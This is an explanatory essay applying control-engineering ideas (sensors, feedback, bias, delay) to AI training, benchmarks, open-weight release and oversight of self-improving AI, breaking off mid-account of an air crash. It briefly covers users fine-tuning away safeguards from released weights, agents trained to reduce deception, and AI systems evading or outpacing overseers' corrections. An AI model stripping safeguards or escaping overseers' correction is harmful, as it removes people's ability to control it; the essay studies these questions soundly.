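# Can feedback correct what its sensors do not measure? Control engineering and the evaluation of AI systems

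## What are open-loop control, closed-loop control and a sensor?

Control engineering deals with keeping a machine or process near a desired behaviour while conditions around it change. Its central tool is feedback. A sensor measures what the system is doing, and a controller compares the measurement with a target and adjusts its output according to the difference. Thermostats, cruise control, autopilots and chemical plants all use feedback.

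Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have built similar arrangements. They score a model's answers and train it on the scores. They test the model before deciding whether to release it, then monitor it in use and fix what goes wrong. How much of control theory applies to these arrangements depends on what serves as the sensor and what that sensor does not measure.

### A timer and a thermostat

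A heater on a timer runs from six to eight every morning, whatever the temperature indoors. If the house overheats on a mild day or stays cold on a bitter one, the heater still runs for the same two hours the next day. Engineers call this open-loop control.

A thermostat adds a measurement of the room's temperature and uses it to switch the furnace on and off, which is closed-loop control. The engineering textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a typical day. It is 50°F outside, and at 6 a.m. the thermostat's setting steps up from 55°F to 65°F. The furnace turns on and supplies heat faster than the house loses it, so the room warms to slightly above the setting. The furnace then turns off, the room cools to slightly below the setting, and the furnace turns on again. The temperature cycles around 65°F until the setting changes.

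All the parts of a control loop are present in that house. The plant is the system under control: the house itself. The setpoint is the value that the controller tries to make the sensor's reading reach, here 65°F. The sensor is the thermometer inside the thermostat, and more generally anything whose reading of the plant the controller uses. The controller turns the gap between reading and setpoint into a corrective action; in this case it is a simple on-off switch. The actuator is the means by which the controller changes the plant, which here is the furnace. A disturbance is an outside influence that moves the plant away from the setpoint, such as wind or an open door. (Some engineers count the actuator as part of the plant. With AI it helps to keep them apart, because a model and the training procedure that alters it are plainly different things.)

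The timed heater has all of these parts except a sensor. It has a plant, an actuator and plenty of disturbances, the clock serves as a crude controller, and whoever set the clock presumably had a temperature in mind. *Control Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Peet, defines an open-loop controller as one that has actuation but no measurement. The textbook's definition is slightly different, and better: control is open-loop if the controller does not *use* a measurement of the output to decide its action. If a thermometer hangs on the wall next to the timed heater, the house has a measurement, but the heater still runs from six to eight. The loop closes only when somebody reads the thermometer and resets the timer. That person is then the controller, with a delay of about a day.

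### The reading and the state

*Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) uses *r* for the setpoint, *x* for the true value of the controlled quantity, and *n* for measurement noise. The sensor delivers *y* = *x* + *n*, and the controller acts on the measured error, *e* = *r* − *y*. The people in the house care about the true error, *r* − *x*, which equals *e* + *n*. A controller that drives *e* to zero makes the reading equal the setpoint, but the temperature equals the setpoint only if *n* is also zero.

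A more common and more serious problem than noise is a sensor that measures the wrong place. The textbook points out that a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire can leave someone in the study uncomfortably cold. One of the textbook's authors has this problem at home, where the new kitchen ovens are against the other side of the wall from the thermostat. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the oven warms the thermostat and the study gets very cold.

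Engineers describe the whole house, study included, by its state. FBSwiki's *System Modeling*, part of the online companion to a control textbook, defines the state as the collection of variables that sum up a system's past for the purpose of predicting its future. For a house that means at least the temperature of every room, and probably of the walls. In the standard linear model the state is a list of numbers, which engineers also write as *x*, and it obeys

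d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, *y* = *Cx* + *Du*,

where *u* is the controller's input and *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are tables of fixed coefficients. Take a house with two rooms, so that *x* = (living room, study), and put a perfect thermostat in the living room. Then *D* is zero and *C* is the row (1, 0). The 1 says that the living room's temperature goes straight into the reading, and the 0 says that the study's does not. It may still be possible to work out the study's temperature indirectly from the readings over time, a property that engineers call observability.

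The textbook also retells a story in which a sensor's reading differs from the state it is meant to measure. A new employee at a nitroglycerin factory was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300°. During an inspection, the supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the employee holding the thermometer under a cold tap.

### Ratings, reward models and benchmarks

A language model can be the controller or the plant in a loop. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), models controlled a heater and a fan. Each model received the current temperature, the ambient temperature and the setpoint, and returned commands for the two devices. When developers evaluate a model to improve it, the model is the plant.

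*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies feedback control to neural networks that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. Earlier researchers had steered such networks by fixing chosen neurons at a constant value, which the paper classes as open-loop control. This often made the robot worse at its task because the constant did not adapt as the situation changed. The closed-loop version computes an error at every time step by subtracting the current value from a target value. When the goal is to make the robot work higher up, for instance, the target is twice the initial height.

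Most AI loops are looser than that. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe it as a control loop in which the model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. The developer starts with a trained language model. People choose the better of two answers to the same query, and the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, usually a second neural network, that scores answers to queries. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

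The scores come from a simple statistical assumption. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual choice, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*))).

Equal scores mean even odds. Training the reward model amounts to finding scores whose differences best fit the choices that people made.

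The reward model is therefore a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that developers train a substitute because nobody has access to the true function by which people value answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "proxy" for the human choices the reward model is trained on, since nobody can write down exactly what people want from a model. So there are two substitutions between what people want and the number that training increases, and either can go wrong without the other.

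Whether people are part of the feedback loop also depends on when they rate answers. In "offline" RLHF, the developer collects people's preferences once, before training. During training, the reward model scores the language model's new answers but no person looks at them, so the loop runs only through the reward model. In "online" RLHF, people rate new answers during training.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, calls any set of tasks presented to a model an "evaluation". It notes that others call the set a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. It also makes a more useful distinction between a test and the "measurement construct" behind it, an abstract concept such as mathematical reasoning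 that nobody can measure directly. This is close to the engineer's distinction between reading and state. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls benchmarks a common measurement tool that cannot meet every objective of evaluation.

### Four loops around AI systems

The table lists four loops in which measurements of AI systems, or of their work, commonly lead to changes. The delays are rough orders of magnitude.

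| Loop | Plant | Sensor | Setpoint | Actuator | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs tests and revises its work | The code or document | Test results, error messages | All tests pass | The agent's edits | Seconds to minutes |
| Training on ratings or automatic scores | The model | Raters, reward model or automatic scorer | The highest attainable score | Updates to the model's weights | Minutes to days |
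| Release decision | The model in its setting | Evaluations before release | Required scores or risk limits | Release, restrict, postpone or retrain | Days to months |
| Monitoring and repair after release | The model and its users | Monitors, user complaints, incident reports | Few or no reported failures | Filters, patches, retraining, withdrawal | Hours to months |

An agent, in the first row, is a system that pursues a goal on its own by using tools and making a series of decisions. The model inside it is the controller, as with the heater and fan, and the plant is the piece of work. In the release decision, the actuator may leave the model unchanged, because refusing to release a model protects the public without fixing the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system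 is safe to deploy.

The release loop and the repair loop can each take months. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), a blog post that applies control vocabulary to AI systems that improve themselves, warns that a long enough delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable. It estimates that a round of improvement will take weeks to months if extensive retraining is involved. In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit said that a deployed model's outputs change the world, but that the path from the model's actions back to its learning was "not really closed, or at least not really fast".

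The table leaves out language models that read their own output, an arrangement that looks like a closed loop. These models write a word or word-fragment at a time, and everything written so far becomes input for the next step. This counts as a closed loop under loose definitions. The blog post *dangers of closed loop ai* calls a system closed-loop if its outputs go back in as inputs, and FBSwiki's *Introduction* asks only that the parts influence each other in a cycle. A commenter under the blog post objected that a model reading its own text is merely "autoregressive", and that a closed loop must also feed back an evaluation of the output against some objective. For questions about correction, the commenter is right. If a model gets a date wrong early in an essay, the wrong date becomes part of its input, but rereading it does not by itself compare it with anything. If the model is told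 to look the date up and rewrite the sentence when the two disagree, there is a sensor, a target and a loop. Models that check their own reasoning unprompted fall in between, with the model's own judgement as the sensor.

### Evaluations that steer and evaluations that check

People use the result of a feedback evaluation to change or select the model. A held-out evaluation is kept out of training and selection and used only to check their results.

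Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used both kinds, and their experiment shows how easily one turns into the other. They set AI agents to work on faults such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. In each round an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator, and the rounds went on for up to 48 hours. On each of three to five benchmarks the score was

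(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

which is 0 for the untreated model and 1 for perfect performance. The agents worked to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so in effect the setpoint was 1.

A further benchmark was hidden from the agents, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. But the researchers then used its results to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so they acknowledge that it had become a validation set for that choice. They had selected nothing using Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, so Petri served as the held-out evaluation. In another part of the same study, on larger models, the agents spent a week improving the Petri scores directly, which made Petri the feedback sensor there.

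Whether an evaluation is held out depends on how people use it, not on what it contains. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to separate the test items they use to adjust their own prompts and settings from those they use for the final result. It suggests starting with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, with no overlap. The guidance lists failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in evaluation. NIST's *FAQs* on its AI Technology Evaluation describe a stricter arrangement, in which the agency tests models on blind data in a sequestered environment.

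Some evaluations do neither job. If a developer runs a safety test and files the score, but would have done the same thing next whatever the score was, the loop is open, just as it is for the timed heater with a thermometer on the wall beside it.

### What "cannot correct" might mean

In the claim that feedback cannot correct what its sensors do not measure, "cannot correct" has at least three meanings. The example of the house with the badly placed ovens shows how they differ.

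The claim that feedback cannot correct what its sensors do not measure is false if "correct" means "change". The heating loop changes the study's temperature all day without measuring it. The furnace warms the study along with the living room, and when the ovens heat the thermostat, the furnace shuts off and the study cools.

If the claim means "cannot detect", it is often but not always true. The thermostat does not measure the temperature in the study, but someone with a good model of the house might infer that the study is cold from how the living room loses heat.

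The most important meaning is "cannot reliably reduce the error". Suppose the person in the study wants 68°F there too. On an ordinary winter day, the furnace reduces the study's error by bringing both rooms close to that temperature. On a baking day, the same controller increases the study's error, even though it is working as designed. The controller acts on the thermostat's reading, so whether it helps the study depends on how the two rooms' temperatures are linked that day.

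The same distinction applies to a model with a fault that no rating, test or monitor detects. Training on the scores may leave the fault unchanged, or may happen to make it better or worse. Feedback corrects the fault only if something in the loop reliably reduces it, even when conditions change.

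## What does a system lose when it runs without feedback?

If somebody leaves a window open on a winter night, a thermostat keeps the furnace on longer, but a heater on a timer does nothing to make up for the lost heat.

Engineers can calculate how much the thermostat helps. The loop gain, *L*, is the factor by which the loop multiplies an error on one trip through the sensor, controller, actuator and plant. Åström shows that feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by 1/(1 + *L*). If the open window would cool the room by 10 degrees without feedback, when *L* is zero, it cools the room by only 1 degree when *L* is 9.

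A better controller can remove the last degree too, without any information about the window. It adds up the measured error over time and turns up the heat as the total grows, a method engineers call integral action. The heat keeps changing while any measured error remains, so the room can settle only where that error is zero, provided that the loop is stable and the furnace is powerful enough.

An open-loop system can still allow for disturbances that somebody anticipated. With a thermometer outdoors, the timer could run the heater for longer on cold days, but that would not help with the window.

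### Black's amplifier

An open-loop controller also depends on its designer's model of the plant. If the furnace gives a fifth less heat than the installer assumed, the house gets a fifth less heat every morning.

Telephone engineers had this problem with amplifiers. Long-distance lines needed repeaters to boost the signal along the way, and the gain of a repeater, the factor by which it multiplies the signal, was hard to keep steady. According to TU Delft's *Black's feedback model*, Black built the first negative-feedback amplifier in 1927 to solve this, and received a patent in 1937. The amplifier subtracts a fixed fraction β of its output from its input. If the raw gain is *A*, the gain with feedback is

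*A* / (1 + *A*β).

With β = 0.01 and a raw gain of 10,000, the closed-loop gain is 10,000/101, or 99.0. If the raw gain falls to 8,000, the closed-loop gain is 8,000/81, or 98.8. That is a loss of about 0.25%, compared with 20% for an open-loop amplifier. Lecture slides from Texas A&M University include an example with the same β and a larger change, in which raw gains of 15,000 and 5,000 give closed-loop gains of about 99 and 98.

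When *A*β is large, the gain with feedback is close to 1/β, here 100, whatever the exact value of *A*. Stanford University's *Feedback* gives the relative shortfall from 1/β as 1/(1 + *A*β), which is about 1% for a raw gain of 10,000. The designer no longer needs an accurate model of the amplifier and needs to know only that its raw gain is large. However, feedback reduces the gain from 10,000 to 99.

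Feedback does not protect the amplifier's gain against changes in β, the fraction of the output returned to the input. If β drifts from 0.01 to 0.012, the gain drops from 99.0 to 82.6, and increasing the raw gain cannot restore it. The network that returns this fraction is in effect the amplifier's sensor, and feedback makes the whole system depend on it.

### Unstable plants

A house is a stable plant. If the heating fails, the temperature inside drifts towards the temperature outside and stays there. A stick balanced on a fingertip is unstable because the further it leans, the faster it falls.

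If an error grows by 10% at each step without feedback, an error of 1 millimetre becomes 117 millimetres after 50 steps. Better preparation that halves the initial error only delays the same failure by about seven steps. A correction planned in advance would have to match the error's size and direction, which nobody knows beforehand. With feedback, a controller can subtract 0.6 times the current error at each step. This leaves 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 of the error, so it halves every step.

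How much measurement does a controller need? Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, answer with a bound. They measure uncertainty about the plant's state by its entropy, in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin known to show heads has an entropy of 0. Their bound is

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*).

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a closed-loop controller achieves. Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction possible without measurement, and *I*(*X*;*C*) is the information the controller has gained about the state. Each bit from the sensor can therefore reduce the entropy by at most one additional bit.

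A simple example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. Flipping it without measuring its state leaves both states equally likely. A controller that measures the state first can flip the system whenever it is in state 1, so the system always ends in state 0. The measurement supplies one bit of information, and using it removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is right only 90% of the time, the system ends in state 0 with 90% probability. The measurement then supplies 0.53 bits of information, and the uncertainty falls by 0.53 bits.

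The bound also shows that a controller needs no sensor if one of its actions forces the system into state 0 from anywhere. In chaotic systems, by contrast, uncertainty grows at every step without measurement, whatever the controller does. If even the best available action doubles the range of possible states, the controller needs at least one bit of measurement per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

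*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the formula for a single round of measurement and action, and mentions an analogous result for repeated rounds in physical systems. Low uncertainty is necessary for control but not sufficient, because the bound limits how precisely a controller can set the system's state, regardless of which state is intended. A controller that flips every 0 and leaves every 1 alone removes the same one bit of uncertainty, but it always produces state 1, even if the goal is state 0.

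### How small mistakes compound

A controller can also operate with feedback but be trained without it. In imitation learning, a developer records an expert doing a task and trains a model to choose the same actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses only the recordings. The trained model may respond to its surroundings at every moment, but nothing it does affects what it learns.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how mistakes can compound when a model imitates an expert. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. One mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no training, so it makes another mistake, and so on. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell bounds the extra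 penalty over a task of *T* steps at ε*T*². In some tasks the penalty does grow with the square of the number of steps.

In the worst case, a model that makes one mistake stays lost until the end of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) multiplies the chance of a first mistake at each step by the number of steps left, then adds up the results. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the model spends about 4.9 steps lost on average, within the bound of 10. If the task is twice as long, the average is 18.8, nearly four times as many.

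If the model could have recovered at once, the expected number of bad steps over the 100 would have been 0.1. The corresponding bound is *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The error rate ε must hold in the situations the model gets into, not only in the expert's, and *u* must be small and not grow with the length of the task. *u* is small on a wide road, where a good driver can steer back to the middle, but on a cliff edge it may be as large as *T*, which removes the improvement.

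Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), aims at the error rate in the model's own situations:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

DAgger closes the training loop. One test used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In a *Super Mario Bros.* game, the behaviour-cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and the recordings never showed what to do right next to one.

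Later work narrows the case against open-loop training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if the developer trains the model with the logarithmic loss, a particular measure of error. Their result for linear growth in *T* assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the model uses one set of parameters at every step, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Under these assumptions, querying the expert during training brings no guaranteed improvement unless the developer knows something more about the task. The earlier theorem still holds for a given error rate per step, but the newer result changes how low a rate developers can expect from training on recordings.

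Foster and colleagues also expect that behaviour cloning is unstable in practice and that interaction helps, and they think existing theory is too coarse to explain either. So training without feedback is risky mainly when the model cannot quite match the expert, when there are few recordings, or when mistakes are hard to undo.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, a problem that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evaluation gap" in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Some benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are named after, for instance because a model can find shortcuts to the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Real use also involves people and situations that test designers did not anticipate.

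One study found that language models fine-tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing a conspiracy theory, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Another study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

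The history of a much simpler model shows the gap in more detail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* notes that Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

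In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the standard alert settings, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis, as summarized in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. A meta-analysis of data on more than 900,000 patients found a pooled AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

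Part of the gap came from the developer and the critics measuring different things, rather than from moving the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

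A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), removes that difference by applying a single clinical definition at four health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four, which had different patients and hospital practices. A hospital could not have learned from the scores alone how well the model worked there. Somebody had to compare the scores with what happened to the patients.

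Epic released a second version in 2022, which addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. The new version did better than the original at all four sites, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied its alert threshold from another could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with false alarms. Even at these local thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally.

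The correction was slow and incomplete. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations using the new version and more than 100 still using the old one.

### Models that nobody can recall

Epic could at least offer its customers an update. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training has set, gives up much more. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues describe three things that the developer then loses:

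- **Sight of how people use the model.** Copies run outside any environment that the developer monitors, so it does not see the requests or the answers.
- **The ability to fix every copy.** A company that hosts its own model can replace it for everyone at once. A company that has published weights can issue a better version, but cannot make anyone adopt it.
- **The ability to withdraw the model.** Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep and share them.

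Users can also remove safeguards, for example by training the model further on harmful requests. The developer has therefore lost much of its ability to observe the released copies (the sensor) and almost all of its ability to correct them (the actuator).

Publishing a model's weights lets more researchers study it, test it for weaknesses and report what they find. The developer may therefore learn more about the model's faults than if it had kept the weights private, and it can use those reports to improve its next model. Other organisations can also monitor and repair the copies they run. But there is no longer a feedback loop that can correct a discovered fault in every copy that has it.

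Protection therefore has to be in place before release, as with any open-loop system. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can protect against later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, although it may also remove some useful abilities. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. A developer can also release a model to progressively larger groups, which keeps the loop closed for a while and reveals some faults before publication becomes irreversible.

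### A rocket with no steering

An AI system that repeatedly improved itself would lose the most without feedback, because each round could change its goals as well as its abilities. Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 blog post that developers should not expect to keep such a system aligned with their intentions by getting its values exactly right at the start.

Millidge imagines a world in which engineers try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at the perfect angle and never steering it. Turbulence and small variations in thrust push the rocket slightly off course. On a straight path of 200 million kilometres, a one-degree error makes the rocket miss by about 3.5 million kilometres, and Mars is less than 7,000 kilometres across. The engineers conclude that space travel is impossible. That is true of their method, but real spacecraft measure and correct their course on the way.

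Millidge thinks that some pessimism about AI repeats the engineers' mistake. If feedback is available, an AI system's initial values need only be good enough for later corrections to work. Developers would test the system after each round of self-improvement and correct any drift with further training or other tools. They would not need a precise theory of how values change, just as Black did not need a precise model of the amplifier.

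The argument depends on several conditions, most of which Millidge states. The system must start reasonably close to the target. The tests must cover most of the ways its values could drift, which Millidge considers feasible because developers have access to everything inside the model. The corrective tools must also push in the expected direction, because a correction that pushes the opposite way increases the error.

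The analogy also leaves out an advantage of spaceflight. Navigators know where Mars is and can measure the distance to it in kilometres, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a model's values are from the right ones. The rocket example is therefore a strong reason to think that an uncorrected process will fail if its errors grow, but a much weaker reason to think that the available tests are good enough to guide corrections.

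### The case for leaving the loop open

Gordon Worley comes close to the opposite conclusion in *dangers of closed loop ai*. An open-loop system may carry out a plan well, but it cannot change the plan in response to the results. An open-loop paperclip machine will not improve itself when it makes too few paperclips. A person has to improve it, and can first ask whether making more is a good idea. Worley therefore proposes restricting AI systems that can modify their own behaviour without a training process that involves a human, and guesses that a moratorium would make people perhaps 20% safer.

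Worley lists several problems with the proposal. No system is perfectly isolated from its own effects. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when somebody connects them. A language model whose weights never change may still adapt through its memory. A closed-loop system could look like an open-loop one until it was too late to control it. People might also improve an open-loop system until it was dangerous.

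One commenter objected that the proposal gets its safety by crippling the system's abilities, and Worley agreed that it would reduce them. Another pointed out that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, with limits on how far and how fast the controller may change anything. A middle course might be to let a system respond to results, but only within a range that people have chosen.

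Worley and Millidge disagree less than they seem to, because they discuss different feedback loops. Worley worries about an AI system that measures the results of its own actions and gets better at pursuing its goal. Millidge wants overseers to measure the AI system and correct the goal. A developer could restrict what the system learns from its own results and also test and retrain it regularly. The two positions conflict when an AI system does the testing and retraining. Millidge would accept AI overseers, whereas Worley singles out AI systems that train other AI systems as a target for a moratorium.

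### When feedback makes things worse

Even a correct measurement can do harm if it arrives late. Let *x*(*t*) be the error at step *t*, and let the controller subtract *k* times the error it measured *d* steps earlier:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *d*).

Suppose that the error has been 1 for some time when the controller starts. The table shows what follows.

| Step | No feedback | *k* = 1.5, no delay | *k* = 1.5, delay of one step | *k* = 0.5, delay of one step |
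|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.13 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.03 | 3.63 | −0.13 |

With *k* = 1.5 and no delay, each correction overshoots, but the error halves in size at each step. With a delay of one step, the same controller is unstable. At step 1 the error is negative, but the controller is still reacting to the old reading of 1, so it pushes the error further down. The swings grow by about 22% per step on average, and the system would do better with no feedback. A smaller correction, *k* = 0.5, works despite the delay. This system is stable only when *k* is below 2 without the delay, or below 1 with it.

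A controller has to correct an unstable plant faster than a stable one, because a slow correction lets the error grow. Åström calculates that a person with a reaction lag of 0.07 seconds can robustly balance a stick only if it is longer than about half a metre. A camera system with a lag of 0.02 seconds could balance one as short as 4 centimetres.

The same thing could happen to a developer who adjusts how readily a model refuses requests. If complaints take months to arrive, they may concern a version the developer has already corrected, and a strong response will overshoot. The developer can make smaller changes, collect the evidence faster, or change nothing else while waiting for it. Millidge suggests the last option for self-improving AI, with the system paused after each round until the tests are complete, though a rocket in flight cannot be paused this way.

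Feedback has drawbacks besides delay. Åström points out that it feeds the sensor's noise into the plant, and that reducing slow disturbances often means amplifying faster ones. He compares this trade-off to a water bed, which rises in one place when pushed down in another.

Open-loop control is the better choice when the plant is stable and predictable, the disturbances are small, and good measurements are slow or expensive. For example, a microwave oven on a two-minute timer usually heats soup well enough without measuring its temperature. Open-loop control also works when an action produces the same result from any starting point, as restoring a computer from a clean backup does. It is a poor choice when errors grow or conditions change, unless the only available feedback would arrive too late or be too noisy to help.

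Developers should sometimes leave a loop open even when they have a good measurement. If they adjust a model during a trial, the final results come from a mixture of versions rather than the one they plan to release.

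## Why can feedback not correct an error that its sensor does not report?

Feedback has a more basic limit than delay, because the controller relies on its sensor's reading. A wrong reading makes the controller move the plant to the wrong place. If the reading does not depend on the quantity that has gone wrong, the controller receives the same input whether or not the error exists.

### A thermostat that reads 2 degrees high

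Suppose a thermostat set to 20°C always reads 2 degrees too high. When the room is at 18°C, the reading is 20, so the measured error is zero and the controller makes no correction. Integral action brings the reading to exactly 20, so the room settles at 18. If someone opens a window, the loop brings the room back to 18.

Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, derives the general result. As before, *r* is the setpoint, *x* the true temperature and *n* the sensor's error, so the reading is *x* + *n*. The controller multiplies the measured error by a factor *K* to set the heat, and the house turns each unit of heat into *G* degrees of warmth. A disturbance *d* changes the temperature by *Gd*·*d*, where *Gd* is a single symbol. The temperature is therefore

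*x* = *GK*(*r* − *x* − *n*) + *Gd*·*d*.

The product *GK* is the loop gain *L*. Moving every *x* to the left, dividing by 1 + *L* and subtracting *r* gives the true error:

*x* − *r* = −*Sr* + *S*·*Gd*·*d* − *Tn*, with *S* = 1/(1 + *L*) and *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

The sensitivity function, *S*, is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback. The complementary sensitivity function, *T*, is the fraction of the sensor's error that ends up in the room's temperature. *S* and *T* always add up to 1, so a loop that suppresses nearly all of a disturbance also passes on nearly all of the sensor's error.

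The table applies the formula to a house that would be at 0°C without heating. An open window would cool the unheated house by 10 degrees. The thermostat is set to 20°C and reads 2 degrees too high.

| Loop gain *L* | *S* | *T* | Error from limited gain (−*Sr*) | Error from the window | Error from the sensor | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −10 | −5 | −1 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2 | −1 | −1.8 | 15.2 |
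| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −1.98 | 17.72 |
| Integral action, once settled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 18 |

More gain brings this room closer to 20, because the other two errors shrink faster than the error caused by the sensor grows. But the room gets no closer than 18, and at that limit the sensor causes all of the remaining error.

The setpoint *r* and the sensor's error *n* enter the loop only as the difference *r* − *n*. A sensor that reads 2 degrees high therefore has the same effect as turning the dial down by 2 degrees, because the controller receives the same input in both cases.

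Engineers can avoid part of this trade-off because *S* and *T* depend on a signal's frequency, or how fast it varies. The two cannot both be small at the same frequency (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*), but disturbances are mostly slow and measurement noise is mostly fast. Designers therefore make the loop gain high for slow signals and low for fast ones, so rapid flicker in a thermometer's reading does little harm. A constant bias, however, is as slow as a signal can be, so it falls where the gain is highest.

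A designer could remove the effect of the bias by making the controller ignore the constant part of the reading. The controller would then also ignore a real, constant shortfall, such as when a furnace always gives less heat than commanded. *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias* (Chandrasekar and Bernstein, 2007) shows that a servo loop with one input and one output cannot settle at its setpoint when the actuator has a constant offset and the sensor has a constant bias. Somebody has to supply information from outside the loop, for instance by checking the thermostat against a second thermometer.

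A reward model that scores confident wrong answers too highly is also a biased sensor. Training a language model more strongly on those scores pushes it further toward giving confident wrong answers.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Amsterdam from Istanbul. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read −8 feet when the aircraft was about 2,000 feet up.

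The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally uses the left altimeter. It switches to the right one only if the left system detects its own fault, but the left system had marked its reading of −8 feet as valid. As the aircraft began its descent, the autothrottle entered a mode meant for the last 27 feet before touchdown and cut the thrust to idle.

The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was reading correctly. As the speed fell, it raised the nose to maintain lift and keep the aircraft on the path to the runway, which slowed the aircraft further. The other loop was acting on a false height, and neither loop was now correcting the airspeed.

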